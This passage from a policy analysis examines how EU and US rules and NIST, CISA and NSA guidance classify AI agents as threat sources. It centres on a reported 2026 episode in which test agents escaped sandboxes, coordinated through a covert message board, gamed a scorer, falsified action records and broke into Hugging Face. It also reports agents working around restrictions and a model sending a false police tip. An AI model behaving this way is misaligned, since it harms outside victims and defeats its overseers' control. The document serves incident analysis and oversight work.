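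The Commission may not have enough staff to use these powers. In their statement, the drafters urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and warned that nobody there was responsible for monitoring the frontier of AI development.

### What a serious-incident report adds

Companies that follow the chapter must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and depends on the harm:

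| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including self-exfiltration | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A company must report harm that its model is reasonably likely to have caused, even without an attacker. The list of reportable harms includes injuries and violations of rights that involve no loss of data, so it covers more than losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

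The most useful part of the report is the analysis of causes. Samwald and colleagues ask for the model outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs and any failed safeguards. Investigators could use that information to distinguish an agent misled by a planted memo, as in Snyk's example, from one with a badly chosen goal. The initial report covers the harm, the model and the chain of events, but the analysis may wait until the final report, due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

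Companies must also report relevant patterns, such as data on near misses. The drafters note that evidence about an incident is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company hears of it, so they want companies to track such information beforehand.

### Threats and incidents defined by their effects

The EU's general cybersecurity laws define a threat by the damage it could cause. The *Cybersecurity Act* (2019) defines a "cyber threat" as "any potential circumstance, event or action" that could adversely affect computer systems, their users "and other persons". This definition covers both a storm and an agent with valid permissions. The EU amended the Act in 2025 to cover managed security services but did not change this definition. The European Commission has since proposed a full replacement in *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026).

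The word "and" in the definition supports a reading that requires a danger to computer systems as well as to people. On that reading, the definition doesn't cover an agent's public attack on the matplotlib maintainer, despite its reference to "other persons". If potential harm to a person were enough, publishing the attack would be a cyber threat, but so would sending any abusive email, which is hard to believe of a law about computer security.

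The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) sets security and reporting duties for organisations, mostly medium-sized or larger, in important sectors. It defines an incident as "an event compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or of services that computer systems provide. Unlike the first part of FISMA's definition, this one does not depend on whether anyone had lawful authority. The Commission's November 2025 proposals to amend the directive were still under negotiation when the AI Act's amendment passed, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

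Suppose a hospital covered by the directive owns the storage agent that deletes backups to save money. The stored data is no longer available, so the deletion looks like an incident regardless of the agent's permissions. The hospital must report the incident if it is significant, which includes being "capable of causing" severe disruption. Losing every backup of patient records surely could cause such disruption.

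Authority still matters to some extent. A hospital that deletes old backups on schedule also makes data unavailable, but nobody would call that an incident. "Compromising" must therefore mean causing a loss that the organisation did not want. This test is easier to apply to agents than lawful authority, because it depends on what the hospital wanted to happen to its data, not on what the agent was permitted to do. The hospital did not want to lose its ability to recover, even though it wanted a lower bill.

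Whether the calendar invitation counts as an incident remains doubtful. The directive lists authenticity separately, but relying on it would make routine invitations incidents too, as under FISMA. Even if the note did count as an incident, it would not be significant, so nobody would have to report it.

Under the directive, national authorities can inspect organisations classed as essential, order audits of them and issue binding instructions on how to prevent or remedy an incident. For example, they could order the hospital to remove its agent's ability to delete backups. They can also impose fines and, if an organisation ignores their orders, seek to have its chief executive temporarily banned from managing it. National response teams receive the reports and can offer technical help.

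ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has a much weaker role. Under the EU's 2019 Act, it advises governments, runs exercises and helps with technical inquiries when governments ask. To analyse incidents itself, it relies on public information and on what governments volunteer. Under the directive, it also receives a summary of anonymised and combined national incident data every three months. ENISA could use these figures to warn of a rise in agents deleting data, but it could not order anyone to stop using the agents.

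| Text | Is the model named as a source? | Must there be an attacker? | Is the calendar message covered? | Who acts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | No | Yes, with a possible exception for "model flaws" | No | Mainly national market surveillance authorities, from December 2027 |
| Code of Practice | Yes, through its propensities and as an insider | No | Only as evidence of a wider tendency | AI Office, with power to fine |
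| Cybersecurity Act, "cyber threat" | No | No | Probably not | ENISA, with advice |
| NIS 2 Directive, "incident" | No | No | Doubtful, and not reportable | National authorities, with binding orders |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | No | For the threats it lists, yes | Only through its rules on permissions | No regulator by itself |

### Whether the effect is enough

Defining an incident by its effect lets the hospital report the lost backups on the first day, before anyone has decided whether the agent made an error, gamed its instructions or pursued a goal of its own. Many safeguards also work whatever the cause. The NIS 2 Directive requires an "all-hazards approach", and its minimum measures include backup management and access control. A second copy of the records in an account that the agent cannot reach protects them from ransomware, fire and an agent that deletes backups to meet a budget.

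This approach makes prevention harder to plan. The directive requires organisations to match their precautions to the likelihood of incidents as well as their severity, and likelihood depends on the source. A hospital can estimate the chance of a flood from the river's history. To estimate the chance that an AI agent will cause an incident, it has to test the model it uses and allow for threat shifting. If the hospital considers only what might happen to its backups, it has no reason to run those tests.

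The minimum measures also imply particular threat sources, such as staff in the case of personnel security and suppliers in the case of supply chain security. None of the measures plainly covers software that chooses a harmful action itself. The supply chain rule comes closest, because it requires organisations to consider each supplier's vulnerabilities and the quality of its products. The hospital could cite this rule when asking the model's developer about the model's propensities. Developers that follow the Code of Practice will have studied these propensities for the AI Office, but they are only required to publish summaries, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

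The threat's source also matters after an incident. Within 24 hours, the hospital must say, where applicable, whether it suspects "unlawful or malicious acts". Its final report must give the type of threat or root cause. Without an agreed entry for the model, one hospital might report a software fault, another a human error and a third an insider. ENISA's combined figures could then fail to show that the same model had deleted data at all three.

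The two reporting systems also require reports at different times. The hospital must tell its national authority or response team about the deletion straight away, because the loss of backups could cause severe disruption. The model's developer must send the AI Office a serious-incident report only once serious harm has followed, perhaps months later when the hospital needs the backups. Until then the deletion is at most a near miss, and the developer may not know about it. Under the directive, national bodies must inform ENISA and other affected countries of cross-border incidents, but the directive's reporting rules do not mention the AI Office. The national authority can make one hospital restrict its agent, while the AI Office, which could press the developer to change the model, may not know about the deletion.

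## The agent break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members wrote the second account with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research.

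### Warning signs

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each agent had to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got into its target. Its instructions were to use one specified flaw, with a warning that any other method would fail. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, without some of the safeguards that its products have, to measure the most the models could do.

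Agents had been getting around their sandboxes in training since May. On 8 May, an agent with no internet access needed online files for a spreadsheet task and tried to reach them through an internal service that supplied software packages. Four days later, another agent used the same service to leave a note asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the notes and added their own. By late May, some agents had reached the internet, and an internal team had noticed the notes and the forbidden access.

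In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test and to the improvised message board, but the people on call decided they did not need to stop it. A week later, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI replaced it, restricted what agents could request from it, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not yet understood that the agents were communicating or why that mattered.

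### From a message board to a break-in

OpenAI then launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible found a new way to leave messages in the package service and asked for ideas. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents had used the resulting message board by 13 July, and that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

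Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They hesitated to submit these flags because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their records and fail them if they had not used the specified flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so according to METR the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags.

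Instead, hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool the scorer. Some thought Hugging Face might hold records of earlier attempts that would show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online and posted them to the board. The next day, agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems, first to read files and later to run their own commands. About 700 agents took part in the attack. OpenAI reports that they gained administrator-level access to a group of servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that the agents had also reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

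Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days later. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists among the report's main findings that OpenAI did not know about the attack. OpenAI discovered its connection to the attack on 20 July, after agents had broken into more of its own research systems and set off another alert.

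### What the agents wanted

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. It had AI tools label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. The reasoning mentioned the scorer in 97 cases and solutions or records of other attempts in 89. The tools also assigned each agent one main motive, which was to understand the scorer for about 60 per cent and to get solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR had no time to check the labels closely and found the two motives hard to separate.

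OpenAI describes the agents more simply as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. If that is right, OpenAI could remove the incentive by keeping the solutions somewhere safer. But if the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, any system that might contain information about the scorer was a possible target.

Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results only the rest of the group could use, sometimes after another agent had pressured them. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied were interested in falsifying the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent did so in small tests. In the cases METR examined, they were trying to fool the scorer. METR found only weak signs of attempts to deceive people, but no agent in its data tried to alert a human.

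METR's evidence has several limits. Under its agreement with OpenAI, it did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, and almost all its data came from a single week. It could not run the model behind about 95 per cent of the activity, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent, to read roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent in the transcript, so METR's account may be too favourable to the agents.

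### Incidents at other companies

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) lists Google, Meta and Anthropic among the companies whose models escaped from tests that summer and hacked real organisations or websites. It links to reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies and that Meta's AI breached an outside firm during a security test. Many researchers at the AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred.

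On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

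In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times reported that the tip was marked as spam, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The model didn't need a stolen password because the form was open to the public. Calling the tip a security incident in the traditional sense would require arguing that it damaged the integrity of police records, but the more obvious harm is the time any detective would lose following it up.

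### The model, the developer, the environment or the task's author

The Hugging Face attack is much easier to recognise as a security incident, but its threat source is open to dispute, with at least four candidates.

The evidence that the model itself was the threat source is strong. METR found no sign that an outsider had tampered with the agents or was directing them, and it understood that OpenAI had not built the research model to display dangerous tendencies. The agents also recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Of the 533 agents already established on the message board, more than 90 per cent joined the attack, which supports Mallah's warning that copies of a model share whatever tendency makes one of them misbehave. However, one agent recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take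 part.

The model was the origin of the threat even where agents were responding to messages from others, as many were. An agent that reads a request on a message board and then attacks a company rather resembles the victim of an indirect prompt injection, but the request came from another agent, usually a copy of the same model. Also, only 25 of the 100 agents in METR's sample gave a direct assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining.

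The task's author is a weaker candidate for the threat source. ExploitGym's creators set the hacking tasks, and they estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. A commenter on the LessWrong edition of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* argues that the test was a significant cause in itself and that developers should retire it.

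The figures suggest that impossible tasks drove agents to the message board. But ExploitGym's creators had not meant to make any task impossible, and an agent could have reported that it was stuck. Even if an impossible task gave an agent a reason to cheat, the agent was still the source of the break-in. The earlier incidents also count against blaming the test, because the agents that first probed the package service in May were working on a spreadsheet and looking for a protein file.

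The test environment had what NIST would call vulnerabilities. It let supposedly isolated agents see traces of one another, and the package service had flaws that its developer did not know about. These vulnerabilities explain how the agents got out, but not why they looked for a way into another company. An ordinary program could have kept fetching packages from the same service without doing so.

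OpenAI is the strongest alternative to the model as the threat source. It reviewed its training records and found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles. One agent, which had to recreate a program without seeing it, managed to reach the hidden original and copy it, and the training process gave it credit. Such out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. OpenAI also removed safeguards, gave some agents enough budget to work for days, and resumed testing soon after agents had taken over its package service. In later experiments, it found that the instructions and software from its products could cut the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

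These decisions made the attack possible and probably more likely. But OpenAI did not start the attack, since nobody there chose Hugging Face as a target or knew what the agents were doing to it. An assessor could still list OpenAI's staff as an accidental threat source, since they made mistakes. That entry would lead to the better configuration and supervision OpenAI needed, but it would be little help in predicting what the same model might try in a properly configured environment, where an assessor has to allow for threat shifting.

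It is best to classify the model as the threat source, and the faults in the environment and in OpenAI's oversight as vulnerabilities. This doesn't settle who is responsible, since OpenAI may be liable for what the model did, just as a dog's owner may be liable for a bite.

It is less clear whether this was specification gaming or a misaligned objective, though a taxonomy entry for the model as a threat source covers both. Trying to pass a test without doing it properly is specification gaming, which is similar to what OpenAI calls "reward hacking". But an agent that gives up its own chance of passing to help the others is no longer pursuing the goal OpenAI gave it, which looks more like a misaligned objective.

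### How the existing taxonomies classify the attack

The table shows only whether the wording of the taxonomies that existed in July 2026 fits the attack on Hugging Face, since many of the laws would not have applied to these two companies.

| Taxonomy | Does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's general table of threat sources | Doubtful | The agents behaved like adversaries, but the adversarial row lists only people, organisations and states |
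| CISA's definition of an insider | No | An insider must be a person |
| NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI | No | It covers attacks on AI systems, and here AI systems were the attackers |
| NIST's draft on misuse | No | Nobody directed the agents at Hugging Face |
| NIST's secure development practices | Doubtful | They cover security during evaluation, but their examples of threats omit the model's own goals |
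| NIST's general AI framework | Yes | The outcome was inconsistent with the intended use |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Doubtful | It accepts the model as a source of risk, but its risk descriptions omit misaligned goals |
| FISMA, and NIST's incident guide | Yes | The agents breached confidentiality without lawful authority |
| The 2015 information-sharing Act | Yes | They made an unauthorised effort to get at private data |
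| CIRCIA | Doubtful | The basic definition fits, but CISA had not finished the rule on which incidents are "substantial" |
| CAISI's request for information | Yes | Uncompromised models threatened confidentiality |
| OWASP's Top 10 | Yes | "Rogue Agents" fits on the broader reading of its definition |
| MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS | Doubtful | ATT&CK can describe the techniques, but both lists require an adversary |
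| The six agencies' May guidance | Yes | It covers goal misalignment and specification gaming |
| Singapore's addendum | Doubtful | Its method could reveal the risk, but the agency mentions only attackers as a source |
| Singapore's Cybersecurity Act | Yes | The agents gained access without lawful authority |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(5) | No | No third party altered OpenAI's system |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | It lists misalignment and "lawlessness" as sources of risk |
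| ETSI's standard | No | The threats it names are attacks on AI systems |
| EU Cybersecurity Act | Yes | A cyber threat is any action that could harm computer systems |
| EU NIS 2 Directive | Yes | The event compromised the confidentiality of data |

The attack fits many more of these texts than the calendar message does, because the agents used other people's credentials and copied private data, clearly without Hugging Face's permission. In four of the six doubtful entries, the doubt is whether a model can be the source.

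The answer mattered less to Hugging Face than to OpenAI. Hugging Face saw an intruder with stolen credentials, so it revoked them and shut the intruder out, as it would have done with a human. OpenAI's staff, however, were looking at activity from one of their own tests. They would almost certainly have stopped an outsider after finding the same signs on 27 June. An incident procedure that treated the model as a possible threat source could have given them a reason to stop the test nearly two weeks before the attack began.

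### Who acted, and on what legal basis

Within days, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the attack as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Their bill would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their AI systems. The US security agencies responded with voluntary guidance in October.

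State attorneys general had powers that did not depend on any definition of a security incident. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a coalition that blames the attack on a failure to test and deploy the technology responsibly. It also says OpenAI had "released" the model, which is misleading because OpenAI was testing a research model internally and did not intend to release it.

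California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. Xinhua reports that the suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC and relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The first prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the second concerns interference with rights that a community shares.

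AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the central allegation, that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public". Bonta also accuses the company of misleading the public about safety. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

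California wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, as well as restitution, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. On that count, the orders and the surrender of profits would matter far more to OpenAI than the penalties.

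Neither legal basis requires the court to identify a threat source, because both concern the company's conduct, but the model's behaviour still matters as evidence. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes Bonta describing models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and try to deceive their monitors. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". That claim is stronger the more OpenAI knew about these tendencies, so treating the model as a threat source can help the case against its developer.

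OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about California's choice of defendant, but it is a poor answer on foreseeability, because a danger the whole industry has identified is easier to foresee. OpenAI could argue more persuasively that nobody knew about some of the flaws the agents used, but the state can point to the agents' earlier escapes in May and June.

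The dispute over the number of incidents also shows how much outsiders depend on what a developer chooses to publish. In July, METR called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators would ask what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training had produced them. METR's own report could not answer the second question because it was outside the agreed scope. OpenAI could also redact the report. METR says the report discloses any important redactions, but some LessWrong readers argue that no such investigation is truly independent. California's subpoena, by contrast, did not depend on OpenAI's willingness to cooperate.

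### Whether established controls are enough

*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that several security specialists think the public has drawn the wrong conclusion from the summer's break-ins, and that established security methods can largely control the problem. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, recommends monitoring agents, limiting their permissions and detecting unusual behaviour, and accepts losing some capability and speed as a result. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne takes the hacks seriously but objects to people using them to support predictions of doom.

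The specialists argue most persuasively against the extreme predictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, replied that this was "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break in, survive or escape the police. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, added that the most capable models need specialised machines that exist only in data centres, so a model could not copy itself and run elsewhere.

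OpenAI's account largely supports Hartman on this attack. The company's monitoring revealed the problem in June, and someone with the authority to stop the test could have done so. OpenAI also found in preliminary experiments that the automatic reviewer it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions it checked.

In a late August post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators had taken a more serious view, calling the attack "a major warning shot" and suggesting that it might be the last such warning. Sandboxes and network restrictions are also established controls, and the agents got past them through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI concludes that "no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust" and that models may attack the controls themselves. It proposes several independent layers of protection, including familiar ones such as least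 privilege and strong authentication, so its practical advice is similar to Hartman's.

Monitoring is harder to reconcile with established practice. METR used roughly $400,000 in computing credits to examine about a week of agent activity, and could not have read the transcripts in time without AI. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models in testing because there is so much data. Security staff are used to monitoring tools that miss things, but not to tools that might help the intruder. METR could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled it about agents that included copies of the same model. A team that considers only outside attackers has little reason to choose a monitor unrelated to the model being watched.

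## The October 2026 US guidance on incidents caused by agents

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which contains ten practices for organisations that train and test agents. It calls the kind of event that OpenAI's agents caused in July an "SI control incident", where SI stands for "super intelligence", the US government's replacement for "AI". NIST's part of the work was done by CAISSI, the centre that had asked about uncompromised models in January under its earlier name, CAISI.

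### Ten voluntary practices

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) raises particular concern about unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this description. The agencies say the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. In its press release, NSA (2026) urges every organisation that uses SI to adopt the practices, but they are voluntary.

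| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit the activity and shut it down |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly |

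Several measures under practice 1 correspond to what went wrong at OpenAI, where agents used a shared software package service as a message board. The agencies recommend that developers use infrastructure once and then discard it, let agents communicate only through intended channels, and restrict network access to an approved list. They also advise developers to look for places where an agent could copy its model's weights or run the model unobserved.

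The agencies also tell developers to expect agents to "frequently" find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Security staff normally assume this about intruders, but the agencies apply the assumption to a company's own agents during ordinary training and testing.

Under Practice 2, the agencies advise developers to set clear criteria for recognising a control incident, score its severity and rehearse the response. According to Johnson, they also want executives more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after the June alert, and written criteria might have led them to a different decision. The agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work, so for now each developer needs its own scale, and two companies may rate the same event differently.

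The agencies also recommend independent auditors. Johnson reports complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on small research groups such as METR, when they could hire established incident response firms. These firms would probably be better at tracing agents through a network, but they may have little experience working out why a model behaved as it did.

### What counts as a control incident

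The definition has four parts.

| Part of the definition | Effect |
|---|---|
| One or more agents take "significant" actions | Leaves out trivial events, without a fixed threshold |
| The actions are "uninstructed" | Neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take them |
| They compromise "explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" | Unwritten limits count |
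| The operator imposed those limits to define the task or to ensure human oversight | The limits that matter are the operator's |

In a footnote, the agencies say that if an agent acts because of a prompt injection or a backdoor intentionally planted in its model, they treat the action as instructed and not as the primary cause of a control incident. The October definition therefore excludes events directed by an attacker, while FISMA and the May guidance from the six allied agencies can cover an event whether or not there is an attacker.

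Another footnote compares the new term with FISMA's definition of an incident. The agencies call the SI system "the source" of a control incident, whereas computer systems or data are the target in a cybersecurity incident. None of NIST's security documents from 2024 and 2025 names the model as a source so directly.

An event can be both kinds of incident. The July attack was a control incident for OpenAI and a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face. The agencies add that a control incident may have nothing to do with computer security, such as when an agent moves physical machinery in unauthorised ways, contacts outsiders without permission or makes unauthorised payments. The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police would count as a control incident if it was significant, without anyone having to argue that it damaged the integrity of police records.

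The definition is based on the operator's control over the agent, not on the harm the agent might do to people. If the owner of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer had set no limits and did not care whom it offended, the agent would have broken none of its operator's rules. The attack would then not be a control incident, however much it hurt the maintainer. Most owners would say that such conduct was implicitly off limits, but the maintainer cannot establish what the owner intended.

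The NSA's press release describes the term differently, as significant actions with real-world impacts "outside of the user's intent". A hijacked agent also acts outside its user's intent, so this wording does not exclude incidents caused by attackers. It also requires real-world impact, whereas the formal definition includes events that affect nobody outside the company. The NSA's three examples are unsanctioned network activity, data theft and system compromise. Someone who read only the press release might record a prompt injection as a control incident and overlook an unauthorised payment.

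### Four events under the definition

| Event | Was the action uninstructed? | Did it break the operator's limits? | Is it a control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent forwards private messages because an attacker's email told it to | No | Yes | No |
| An agent without email access puts a message in a calendar invitation | Yes | Yes, an implicit limit | Probably only a near miss |
| An agent misreads a request and deletes too many emails | Yes | Doubtful | Probably not |
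| An agent with vague orders to cut a storage bill deletes backups | Yes, on the natural reading | Yes, if keeping backups was an implicit policy | Probably |

The hijacked agent is easy to classify unless it does more than the attacker asked. Suppose a filter blocks the forwarded messages and the agent disables the filter, which the email had not mentioned. The agencies would apparently still treat this as instructed, because the footnote applies to actions "resulting from" an injection. They interpret an operator's instructions more narrowly, and count an action as instructed only if someone directed the agent to take that specific action. A broader test would count almost everything an agent does as instructed, because agents are nearly always working on a task somebody gave them.

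The agencies therefore attribute more of an agent's behaviour to an attacker than they would to its operator. That makes sense when the urgent step is to remove the malicious email. But investigators could then miss a model's tendency to disable any filter that gets in its way, whoever set the task. They could avoid this by recording the model's contribution as a secondary cause, which the agencies' phrase "primary cause" allows.

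Messages between agents raise a similar problem. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had read requests from other agents. If those requests came from an "adversarial source", the agents that followed them were acting on instructions. The words "one or more SI agents" allow the group to be treated as a single source. This is the better reading because neither OpenAI nor an outside attacker had directed any of the agents to attack the company.

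The calendar invitation fits this definition better than FISMA's. For the note to count under FISMA, a federal agency would probably need a policy worded broadly enough to cover it. Under the October definition, withholding the email tool can count either as a control or as evidence of an implicit policy. However, one harmless note to a colleague is not significant.

The note could still be an "SI control near-miss", which the agencies define as an occurrence that presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. An agent that has discovered how to send messages through a calendar might next send confidential prices to a client that way. A developer following the guidance would therefore have a reason to record the note even though it did no harm.

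Deleting more emails than the user asked for is harder to classify. The request set a task and was not obviously a policy, control or security measure, though it arguably defined the task's scope implicitly. The agencies' introduction gives this reading some support by describing incidents in which SI systems "do not act as intended or authorized". However, this reading would make every misunderstood request with serious results a control incident. An error more easily counts as a control incident when it crosses a boundary, even if the agent does not know it is crossing one. For example, an agent restricted to a test database might wipe the live database after mistaking it for the test one.

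The case of the vague instruction depends largely on what counts as "implicit". The company told its agent to cut the storage bill but did not tell it to delete backups, and most people would agree that keeping usable backups was an implicit requirement. But the operator decides afterwards what was implicit. A company that wants to blame the model's developer may claim that the agent broke many implicit rules, while one that would prefer not to report anything may argue that an order to save money, combined with permission to delete, amounted to an instruction to delete the backups. The agencies reduce this problem by advising developers to give agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and limits.

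### Motives and attackers

An investigator can apply the definition without deciding what the model's goals were. The investigator needs evidence of what the agent did, what people had told it to do and what limits they had set. METR found it hard to separate the two main motives behind the July attack, but OpenAI could have classified the attack as a control incident without knowing the motive, because nobody had told the agents to break into Hugging Face.

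However, the investigator has to decide whether an attacker was involved, and it is hard to prove that none was. An injected instruction may sit in an agent's saved notes for weeks before the agent acts on it. A developer that doesn't want to report an incident could keep looking for an injection indefinitely. It would be safer to treat an unexplained action as a control incident from the start and reclassify it if evidence of an attacker turns up. This is one reason practice 5, collecting and keeping evidence, matters.

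The definition does not include motive, so a log of control incidents would not distinguish an agent that accessed the wrong database by mistake from one that concealed sabotage, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the simulated laboratory. A developer would need a separate field for motive, which it could fill in later.

The government also uses a broader term, "SI incident". In its November workshop report, NIST applies it to attacks and misuse as well as to agents' unintended actions. The hijacking of an agent is therefore an SI incident but not an SI control incident. NIST plans further work on how responsibility is divided among developers, deployers and users, and it may also have to explain the difference between the two terms.

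### Notifying the government and the victims

Practice 9 asks organisations to notify the government. Like the other practices, it is voluntary, so a developer that tells nobody faces no penalty under the guidance itself. FISMA requires federal civilian agencies to report their incidents to CISA, and according to CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, this includes incidents on systems that contractors manage for them. An agency would therefore have to tell CISA if an escaped agent copied its data from a contractor's server, but if the agent copied a private company's data, practice 9 would let the agent's developer decide whether to notify the government.

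Developers have been slow to tell victims. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the country's social services agency, in June. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox. Better monitoring might have helped OpenAI discover the breach sooner, but the delay after that was in communicating it.

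In a TechRadar opinion piece published on 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies do not appear to have replied, but they could point to practice 8, on coordinating with affected parties, and to their advice that developers create channels for outsiders to report control incidents.

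The criticism is still partly valid, because these measures protect a victim only if the developer adopts them. A reporting channel also helps only a victim who knows whose agent to report. Hugging Face shut its intruders out a week before OpenAI discovered whose agents they were, so during that week Hugging Face could not ask the developer what the agents were trying to do.

### CISA's alert on human attackers

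CISA has also published advice for potential victims, but it concerns agents that people use to carry out attacks. Its 30 November alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), describes tools such as ARTEX, PentAGI and HexStrike, which use agents to automate stages of an attack. By November, CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations.

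In these incidents, the threat source is the human attacker. CISA says the tools let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try more routes, but do not change their methods or the weaknesses they target. An assessor using NIST's general table of threat sources could keep these attackers in the adversarial row and raise their capability rating. The assessor might also need to raise the estimated likelihood of attack for a small organisation that once seemed an unlikely target.

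CISA advises organisations to take systems off the public internet where possible, install security updates promptly, limit permissions and divide their networks. It also advises them to watch for bursts of activity and disabled security tools. These measures would help against an agent that had escaped from a developer's test. But the alert does not mention agents acting without instructions, so a victim relying on it might look for a criminal and not think to ask AI companies about their tests.

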